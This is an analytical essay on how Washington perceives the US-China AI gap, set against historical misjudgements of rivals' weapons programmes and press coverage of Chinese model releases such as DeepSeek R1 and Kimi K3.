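Hacking is the main exception to the claim that armed forces need years to absorb AI, because a hacking model does not have to fit inside a missile or survive jamming, and a small team can run it from an ordinary data centre. The House report says that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October 2026, using an open-source Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If individuals can use a released model this quickly, military cyber units probably can too, so a lag of a few months may matter more in hacking than in submarine warfare.

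### Closed military systems

Very little is public about the AI systems that either country's armed forces use. The public evidence on American systems consists of company names, strategy documents and contracts, such as Anthropic's $200 million agreement of July 2025. The evidence on Chinese systems consists of procurement notices, doctrine, parades and the Pentagon's list of companies with military ties, to which it added Alibaba and Baidu in February 2026. None of this shows how well a system performs, how many units have it or whether their officers rely on it.

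Estimates based on computing power are least useful for the systems that may matter most in battle. A secret general-purpose model at the frontier would need a very large data centre, which analysts would have some chance of noticing. But a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage or detects submarines by sound can be small enough to train on a few hundred chips. Its quality depends mainly on recordings and images that only the armed forces have, which do not appear in customs records or satellite photographs.

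## Past misjudgements of a rival's weapons and computers

Long before AI, American officials had to judge foreign programmes they could not inspect, and historians can now compare some of their estimates with what the rival had. The officials overestimated the rival in four of the five cases here and underestimated it in the other, the Soviet atomic bomb. That ratio is a poor guide to how often analysts err in each direction, because historians write more about famous mistakes than about estimates that turned out right.

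### A German bomb and a Soviet one

Scientists in Britain and the United States had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission. Germany had also begun uranium research two years before the Americans, as HistoryNet recounts, and had quickly rebuilt a damaged Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which could be used in a reactor. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the American reactor laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American one was due. He had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that German physicists with the same knowledge would take the steps he wanted to take. The warning also helped his case for a faster American programme.

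German leaders chose differently that same month. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. Germany kept only a small programme of reactor research. British intelligence had worked this out by the end of 1943, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, would not accept the conclusion as final until all the evidence against it had been explained. In November 1944, a team led by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, which followed the Allied armies into German laboratories, found papers in Strasbourg that ended most of the doubt. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his description of them as "irrefutable documentary evidence" that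 Germany had no atomic weapons.

The United States launched the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb. The project took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944 and continued after that fear had gone. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project. That is doubtful for the first half of the year, because Germany had not yet decided against a full-scale bomb programme, so a spy could not have reported that decision.

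After the war, American analysts made the opposite mistake and underestimated Soviet progress towards a bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates of the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the analytical office of what became the CIA. In October 1946 ORE expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Air filters on an American weather plane picked up radioactive traces on 3 September. Burr (2009) found that ORE's analysts, who had little contact with scientific intelligence, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date on 20 September. President Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

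In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director admitted to Truman that its analysts had to base their dates for a Soviet bomb on American, British and Canadian experience. But the Soviet physicists already knew that a bomb would work, and they had German specialists, published American research and stolen American secrets. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates did not believe that the spying had helped, but Burr says it saved the Soviets a year or two.

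ORE also relied heavily on a bottleneck in uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade uranium ore in the Soviet Union, the Americans and British had bought up foreign sources, and export controls covered the equipment. Then a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of distilled calcium a month for the Soviet Union. Calcium of that purity and in that quantity had no use except in making uranium metal, and the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. ORE judged that Soviet ore reserves could not support a project as large as the calcium implied, so it doubted the project instead of revising its estimate of the reserves. In fact, the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about, and they used ore that was often only 1 to 2% uranium.

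Houghton, whose dissertation compares the two cases, notes that the surprise confused American leaders all the more because their intelligence services had judged the German programme correctly in 1944. Access probably explains much of the difference, since Goudsmit could enter German laboratories, while no American could enter a Soviet one. Some errors also last a long time. Steury, writing in the CIA's journal, says in passing that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg had been "on the verge of building a bomb", a claim that Goudsmit's papers contradict.

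The loss of the American atomic monopoly helped produce NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending. Analysts also began to overestimate Soviet capabilities. In October 1949, Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States, but by Burr's account the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

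### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and soon launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the country was mass-producing such missiles. Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history released in 2011, reports that a CIA paper accepted this claim as fact four months later. Khrushchev was bluffing. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

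The table compares the number of Soviet launchers American agencies expected, in an estimate they approved in February 1960, with the actual number.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Howard Stoertz, who worked on the earlier estimates, recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that analysts worked out the earliest possible dates by which the Soviets might have 100 or 500 missiles, both arbitrary numbers. Politicians compared these possible missiles with the ones the United States planned to build. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the estimates now described what the Soviets would probably do, and senators demanded to know why the administration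 had changed the basis of its estimates. The new forecast for mid-1961 was still at least 35 times too high.

The analysts' main mistake was expecting the Soviets to deploy their first missile, the SS-6, widely. This was a reasonable inference from good evidence, since the Soviets kept testing it. But the SS-6 needed enormous support facilities and a fuel that crews could not store in it for long. Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

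By April 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. CIA analysts calculated from American experience that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but found no trace of them. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, Air Force analysts replied that the missiles could be anywhere the U-2 spy planes had not photographed. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph suspected sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union stopped.

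That August the Air Force forecast that the Soviets would have 700 missiles by mid-1963, while the CIA's director forecast 400 and the Army and Navy 200. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the estimate and say the footnotes advanced the short-term interests of the armed services. The Air Force had the most to gain from a high figure because it operated the American bombers and long-range missiles. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and presumably preferred a low figure, but their forecast was the most accurate.

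Satellite photographs settled most of the argument. The first usable ones arrived in August 1960, and better ones in the summer of 1961 showed what a deployed missile site looked like. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also told the CIA and the British that the missile gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), now available from the State Department. A later count put the number at four, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, that wrongly attributes that figure to the September estimate. The agencies now forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again and forecast about 250.

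The same estimate listed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them close enough to hit Western Europe. The Soviet Union had therefore built a large missile force, but most of it could not reach the United States.

In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy attacked the government over a supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the scare sped up American deployment. Some of that deployment would have happened anyway, because the first American intercontinental missile became operational in September 1959, before any Soviet one. By 1961 the United States had about 40 such missiles.

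### Soviet cybernetics, 1961 to 1966

In the early 1960s, CIA analysts tried to judge a plan to run an economy by computer. Satellites could not photograph such a plan as they could a launch site, so the analysts relied mostly on what its supporters wrote.

In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics, a science of control and communication in machines and living things. Soviet critics denounced it as a pseudo-science in the early 1950s, but after Stalin's death its advocates won it official approval. They proposed to connect regional computer centres in a national network through which planners would manage the whole Soviet economy. In October 1961 Soviet cyberneticians published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. The Communist Party's new programme gave the field a role in building communism, and newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism".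 *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet*, by the historian Slava Gerovitch (Baltic Worlds, 2009), describes the American reaction.

John J. Ford, the head of a CIA task force on the subject, took these declarations for state strategy. On 15 October 1962 he spoke to Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, until news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Two days later he sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to the president, writing as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position. He claimed that the communist countries had a joint programme to win the Cold War through cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy". On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger warned Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviet Union might run whole industries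 with computers that taught themselves. He concluded that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting cybernetics.

The CIA's later reports were more specific, so readers can compare them with what existed. The institute in the table is the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, which the Soviet government created in 1963 to design the system.

| CIA report | Claim | What existed |
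|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Architects were drawing up plans for the network's centre in Moscow | The institute had a few crowded rooms and no computer. Its own building took until the mid-1970s |
| 1965 | Regional computer centres would be connected by 1967 | Few centres had more than one machine, and none belonged to a network. The institute got its first computer in 1967 and put it in a local high school |
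| 1966 | 350 computer centres "might become nodes" of a national system | All of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. The institute's first network consisted of two machines |

The shortage of computers was only part of the problem, so an American analyst could have counted every computer in the Soviet Union and still missed the resistance from officials and the military. Computerised planning threatened the power of the officials who did the planning, and they delayed the reform with reviews and reorganisations until it stopped. The Ministry of Defence was building its own network but refused to share it with the economists. It replied that it was getting all the money it asked for, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any.

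President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare American and Soviet work, and Wiesner set up a panel of experts. One member, the computer scientist Willis Ware, had published an account of an American delegation's visit to Soviet computing centres in 1959. Another, the economist Kenneth Arrow, judged that Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than similar work under way in American companies. He added that the Soviets were collecting a vast amount of economic data but that nobody knew how to use it well. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union himself in 1964, and a champagne bottling plant was the only modern automated factory he could find.

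Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who worked with the panel, later wrote in a memoir that it had called the CIA's document a "fairy story", and that endorsing it would have brought American AI research all the money it could use for years. The panel's finding deserves extra weight because it went against the experts' own interest, although Simon was praising his own side's honesty. The panel's work ended after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. The CIA sent its 1964 report to about a hundred officials and published more in the next two years. In 1966 it was still describing a planned development of the field under the Soviet cybernetics council, at a time when the economists' reform was making no progress.

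The scare's effects are hard to establish. From 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) funded AI research lavishly. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran that funding, was close to Wiesner and had worked with two members of the panel. Gerovitch suggests a link between the scare and the funding, but he cites no funding decision that mentions Soviet cybernetics, and Licklider had already published his plans for linking people and computers in 1960. The scare may even have cost some researchers money, because it associated the word "cybernetics" with communism and made federal agencies wary.

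### Japan's Fifth Generation and DARPA's reply

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason with stored knowledge. Unlike most American computers, the machines were designed to use many processors working in parallel and software based on formal logic. The announcement surprised Western computer scientists. They had little to examine except plans, but they took the plans seriously because Japanese companies had already beaten Western ones in cars and semiconductors.

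Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck called the project "Japan's computer challenge to the world" in the subtitle of their 1983 book, *The fifth generation*. Feigenbaum was an authority on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and had helped found companies that sold them. He was well placed to understand the Japanese plan, but also stood to gain if Americans responded to it.

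Japan's record with cars was weaker evidence than it seemed. Earlier government programmes had mostly helped Japanese companies catch up with products that already existed elsewhere, whereas this one was trying to get ahead. One observer told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that it was natural for the Japanese to make mistakes in such an attempt. Seven years after the project started, observers still disagreed about whether it was succeeding, even though they could see the hardware. The newspaper reported that the project had veered away from advancing AI, but experts at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois were impressed by the machine, and one of them, Ewing Lusk, considered the project "pretty much on track".

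The Japanese project helped DARPA win money from Congress for the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to advance AI software, chips and computer design together. DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with "critical problems in defense" rather than with Japan. The Pentagon asked for an increase from $50 million to $95 million for fiscal 1985, according to a trade newspaper article copied to an online discussion group by Newman (1984) in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*. War on the Rocks puts the programme's total cost between 1983 and 1993 at over $1 billion.

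Fear of Japan was only part of the reason Congress funded the research. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, with winning support in Washington by promising specific military applications, including a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. His colleague Robert Kahn thought it almost futile to make such promises, because nobody could predict what the research would produce. Congress was therefore paying for weapons technology as well as a response to Japan, and it is hard to tell how much it would have paid for the weapons technology alone.

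Cooper's promises resembled the Japanese ones. A Soviet analyst who read them as a forecast in 1983 would have expected American robot vehicles and electronic co-pilots within a few years. In responding to Japan, the United States had also chosen some of the same techniques, including parallel machines and expert systems, so it risked repeating any mistakes Japan had made in choosing them.

DARPA later commissioned a history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), and then withdrew its support. The official responsible reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the records. They found that even DARPA veterans of the programme disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements, so a foreign analyst with only the published plan had little chance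 of working out what the programme's billion dollars had bought.

### Where the errors came from

In three of the cases, Americans treated an announced aim as an achievement or a reliable forecast. Khrushchev wanted to frighten Washington, the Soviet cyberneticians were lobbying their own government for money and influence, and the planners in Tokyo probably believed what they wrote. An analyst who asks whom a statement is meant to persuade can often tell how much to discount it. Loud advocacy may mean that the advocates have not yet got what they want.

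Mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival will act as one's own side would, has led to both overestimates and underestimates. Compton thought the Germans were closer to a bomb than they were because he expected them to make the same choices as the Americans, while ORE expected the Soviets to need as long as the Americans had and so predicted their bomb too late. But the CIA's analysts also used American experience to calculate how many workers a large missile deployment would need, which gave them good reason to doubt that one existed. A state's own experience seems to be a better guide to what a programme physically requires than to what a rival will choose or how long it will take.

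Ford made nearly the opposite mistake by imagining that a unified Soviet Union with a single plan faced a disorganised America. A little more mirror imaging would have helped him, because Soviet ministries fought over budgets much as the American armed services did.

The estimators' interests affected several of the estimates, but not all of these were wrong. The Air Force benefited from high missile estimates and was wrong, while the Army and Navy probably benefited from low ones and were nearly right. Knowing who benefits from an estimate helps a reader decide which one to check first, but doesn't show whether it is accurate.

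### The defence of worst-case estimates

Groves continued to treat a German bomb as possible because he considered it too terrible to risk. This was a sound rule for making decisions. If facing a threat unprepared would be 50 times as bad as the burden of preparing for it, preparation is worthwhile whenever the chance of the threat is above 1 in 50. A general can therefore think that a rival probably has no secret weapon and still be right to prepare for one.

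The Soviet atomic bomb is the strongest case for planning on the earliest date in an intelligence estimate. Officials who planned on the most probable date given by the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) were wrong by almost four years, while those who planned on its earliest date, mid-1950, were wrong by less than one. The CIA was surprised again in August 1953, when the Soviets tested a thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

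Yet even ORE's worst case was too optimistic. In June 1947 its analysts called January 1950 "the absolute lower limit" for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one four months before that. The analysts had assumed that the Soviets would progress as fast as the Americans had, and did not allow for faster progress.

The defence also justifies only preparing for a possible threat, and the missile gap shows how easily people come to predict a threat that is only possible. The Arms Control Association finds the same habit four decades later, in a 1999 American estimate of foreign missile threats. The estimate covered both likely and possible developments but put the worst cases first, so hurried readers would have remembered those.

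### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments can test a rival's open-weight AI models and check claims about them within days, whereas analysts in 1959 had no way to test an SS-6 missile. Outsiders will probably also discover when a company exaggerates what such a model can do. This makes a repeat of the cybernetics scare less likely for released systems. In that case, the CIA's reports described a network that did not exist, so outsiders could not test it.

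Bluffing about unreleased AI systems may be easier than Khrushchev's bluffing about missiles was. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a warning from AI expert Missy Cummings that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and so lead others to spend heavily on imitating something that may be unachievable. Khrushchev's bluff lasted until satellites photographed the launch sites, but no camera can photograph a model on a private server. The lack of a big enough data centre would be evidence against a very large secret project, just as the lack of construction workers was evidence against a large missile force. However, a missile force needs a site for every few launchers, while copies of one model can run on any suitable computers a government owns.

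A secret AI project can also train and test a model without releasing anything that a foreign sensor would detect. The first Soviet nuclear test, by contrast, released radioactive dust into the air, where an American plane collected it.

ORE's reasoning about uranium is the closest parallel to current practice. ORE concluded from the scarcity of uranium and from export controls that the Soviet Union must be years behind. Analysts who infer the quality of Chinese models from China's shortage of advanced chips reason similarly, and they can be wrong in similar ways. Smuggled and rented chips resemble the uranium that ORE did not know about, efficient training methods resemble the Soviet use of low-grade ore, and distillation gives Chinese developers some of the help that spies gave Stalin's physicists. But analysts of Chinese AI can check their chip-based estimates against a new open-weight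 model every few months, whereas ORE had no Soviet bomb to examine when its uranium estimate conflicted with the evidence of calcium from Bitterfeld.

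## How the gap is perceived in Washington and Beijing

Most politicians and investors hear about a new Chinese model from headlines and public rankings, days or months before any government publishes its own test results. After the releases of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, many Americans concluded that China had caught up. Later measurements didn't support that conclusion in either case, but the belief persisted.

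### DeepSeek R1

R1's low training cost shocked people as much as its ability did. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes the reaction to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained the model for about $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss in American stock market history, presumably because investors thought good models would now need fewer chips.

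OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company had already told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it was four to six months ahead of its competition. R1 arguably confirmed this estimate, although The Washington Times (2025) reported that R1 called it into question. R1 reached one level of performance 4.3 months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. An official who believed OpenAI's estimate had less reason to be surprised by R1 than one who assumed a lead of years.

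The public had no official number. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the American testing centre examined R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. Britain's institute had published many evaluations of American systems, but none devoted to a Chinese model until K3.

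CAISI released its first public evaluation of R1 eight months after the model came out. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "DeepSeek lags far behind", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). But GovConExec's list of the American models in the comparison includes GPT-5, which was released that August. Comparing a January model with an August one provides little evidence of how close R1 was to the frontier in January, when people formed their opinions of it.

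### Kimi K3, 16 to 23 July 2026

Moonshot released K3 on a Thursday. The same day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that China "appears to be rapidly erasing" America's lead. On Friday, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*, and on Saturday its *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the lead as "all but erased". The Friday and Saturday articles both relied mainly on K3's first place in Arena's votes on front-end coding, so the wording probably changed more because of editing than because of new tests.

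Friday's article included facts that contradicted its headline. K3 also finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking and cost 40% less, but Opus 4.8 had stopped being Anthropic's best model in June. Axios wrote that K3 had caught up with the American frontier of "just weeks ago", which implies that the US still had a short lead. It also mentioned distillation, smuggled chips and stronger forthcoming American models. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that even Moonshot said K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

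In the spring, an official estimate from CAISI had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind, and Axios suggested that this "cushion" might have collapsed. But CAISI based its estimate on nine tests of whether a model can solve problems, while Arena counts which of two outputs users prefer, so part of the apparent collapse came from switching measures. On the day of the headline, NIST also published a CAISI assessment that implied a lag of about six months for another Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

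The belief that the lead had almost vanished spread anyway. Chow (2026) wrote on 22 July, in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, citing new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The article discloses that Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on".

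| Date | Source | Description of the gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Axios | China is "rapidly erasing" the lead | Early results for K3 |
| 17 July | Axios | China "just erased" it | Arena votes and price |
| 17 July | CAISI | About six months for GLM-5.2 | Combined score on many tests |
| 18 July | Axios | "All but erased" | Arena votes |
| 22 July | Chow | Weeks instead of months | New models from Moonshot and Alibaba |
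| 23 July | The Next Web | A record-low 6% | Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, before K3 |
| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI | K3 "significantly below" the frontier | Hacking tests only |

The joint British and American study, which came out six days after Axios's headline, was strong evidence that K3 had not erased the lead in hacking, but it could not show whether K3 had caught up at building websites or in general ability. The study also warned that completing the simulated network attack was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models", a finding that reassuring summaries could easily leave out.

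Lutnick posted on X about a CAISI report, apparently this one, and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and still a White House adviser, replied. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, says Sacks used the exchange to repeat his case for American primacy and minimal regulation. Marcus accepts CAISI's findings but denies that regulation is why China is catching up. CAISI's report was more reassuring than the news a week earlier, but Sacks's advice had not changed. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) had quoted him that week calling K3's high rankings "concerning" and blaming data-centre bans and proposals for federal approval of new models.

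Some press coverage then turned dismissive. A week after K3's release, Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* summed up the early technical verdict as "meh" and described a pattern of Chinese models that look great on paper and then disappoint. That was probably too harsh, since K3 ranked third on a broad index that month.

In August, Khanna told Lutnick that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind. In September, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), reported that China appeared to be erasing the American lead, although K3 had by then slipped down the rankings. By late November, the headline of Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months. Press descriptions had gone from no gap to as much as nine months in about 19 weeks. Estimates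 based on many tests changed much less. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months in May and six in July, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put it at six or seven in December.

### Qian's "but China" bundle

If the measured lag is fairly stable, something else must explain why so many people in Washington think China has caught up or soon will. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, offers an explanation in a 2026 essay for ChinaTalk. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States could regulate the pace of AI more comfortably if it were further ahead, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough. People who have not decided how large a lead would satisfy them cannot settle their argument with a better estimate of the gap.

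Qian argues that the belief rests on a "but China" bundle of six claims that people use against American regulation. Three are that China has the talent, electricity and data it needs to speed up AI development soon. The other three are that, once a model is built, China is good at selling AI, getting people to use its open-weight models and spreading the technology through its economy. On this view, America's only advantage is at the frontier, so it must not lose any of that lead. Qian thinks people who make these claims often mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and a few striking examples for the general pattern.

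The talent claim usually relies on well-known people who returned from the United States, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. This is good evidence against a mass return, but it covers only people who had already moved to the United States, not new graduates who never leave China. 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's top researchers stay there to work. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. DeepSeek's small staff could also be a sign of unusual productivity, given how close its models come to those of much larger companies.

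China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of Chinese electricity and that China produces less per person. The per-person figure matters little, because a data centre needs spare power at one site, whatever the size of the population. Qian argues more convincingly that China's main constraint is a shortage of advanced chips and memory. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it does not make up for the shortage.

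American and Chinese laboratories use much the same text for the first stage of training, although China is often said to have a data advantage because of its surveillance system and its government's view of data as a strategic asset. Most of this text comes from the internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat also block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another.

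More of the progress now comes from later stages of training, which need specialised data. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that those stages' share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while the first stage's share falls from 67% to 7%. Chinese laboratories still buy specialised data because China's industry for producing it is young. Qian is asking only about frontier models, though surveillance footage might be very useful for military systems that recognise faces or vehicles.

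Qian judges each advantage by whether it could change who leads at the frontier during an American slowdown. That test is sensible for a slowdown of a year or two, but over ten years, power stations and graduates could matter a great deal.

The reaction to K3 only partly fits Qian's account of where the belief comes from. Axios's main evidence was a ranking of what models can do, which is a narrow measure of capability. But Axios also emphasized price and open weights, and concluded that America could not stop the rest of the world from choosing a cheaper alternative. Those points belong to the downstream half of the bundle. Qian's more general point, that people afraid of losing a race seize on selective evidence that they are losing it, fits the week in July very well.

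### The case that adoption matters more than the lag

Some analysts would accept Qian's facts but think a lead of several months is the wrong thing to watch. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Bloomberg that China is offering cheaper and more accessible models across the developing world, and that the influence this brings may matter as much as who builds the strongest model. He also warned that if switching becomes harder over time, America could keep the best technology but lose influence over much of the world, according to *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of the Bloomberg article by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ.

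Fedasiuk reaches a similar view for different reasons. In a passage quoted in the newsletter Faster, Please (*Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!*), he argues that the race to train the best model has reached "a sort of equilibrium", in which Chinese laboratories reproduce and release each American advance within months. He would therefore pay more attention to what determines who can serve AI to the world's users, including memory production, chip packaging, the speed of data-centre construction and spare grid capacity. This makes electricity important again, but for running models rather than developing them.

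There is some evidence that Chinese models are widely used. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter over 30 days in September and October 2026, handling about 85 trillion tokens. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third, and Tencent and Xiaomi also had models in the top ten. But OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and counting tokens favours cheap models that write a lot.

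Chinese AI companies, however, trail American ones in revenue and consumer use. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. China may therefore be ahead in low-cost use by developers but far behind in paid use.

Remler's warning depends on whether customers become locked in, and the OpenRouter figures are weak evidence of that, because developers who switched to DeepSeek this easily could switch just as easily to a cheaper American model. A government that has trained its staff and built its public services around one supplier would find switching much harder.

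Remler and Fedasiuk make a good case for measuring adoption separately, but not for treating it as evidence of parity at the frontier. If they are right that a few months' lead has little value, losing part of it would do little harm. People who cite the adoption of Chinese models as a reason to hurry at the frontier also need to explain why faster progress there would win back customers who chose those models on price.

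### Who gains from each picture

The reaction to K3 showed how readily people use a test result to support a cause they already favor. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reported that within a day of the release, Sacks had blamed regulation, the investor Vinod Khosla had blamed immigration policy, and Marcus had questioned why American companies were spending $1 trillion on AI infrastructure when China spent so much less. K3's scores could not show which of these explanations was right.

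*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation in the AI policy publication Transformer, examines who has used the story of a race and what they wanted. It draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. That paper traces how the technology industry has used the story to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist then at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

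Companies facing new rules benefit if China seems close behind. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements on the same theme in 2025.

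The same fear helps companies that want public money or contracts. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most things people can. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was only a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

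The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The investigation doesn't separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of rapid progress in AI, which would have raised military interest anyway.

Advocates of export controls benefit from a slightly different picture, in which China is behind because it lacks chips but would catch up if it got them. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay by an opponent of the controls, quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying in May 2025 that people had overhyped DeepSeek but that it might become a closer competitor with unlimited compute. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so controls that slow DeepSeek also help Anthropic's business. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it sells chips. It calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Its chief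 executive, Jensen Huang, also dismissed concerns about Chinese open-weight models after K3's release.

Investors can profit from either belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 urging a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. He then started a hedge fund, now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. If customers decided that cheap Chinese models were good enough, the owners of those data centres would lose money. NDTV reports that Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, thought K3 could force investors to reconsider their assumptions about the industry.

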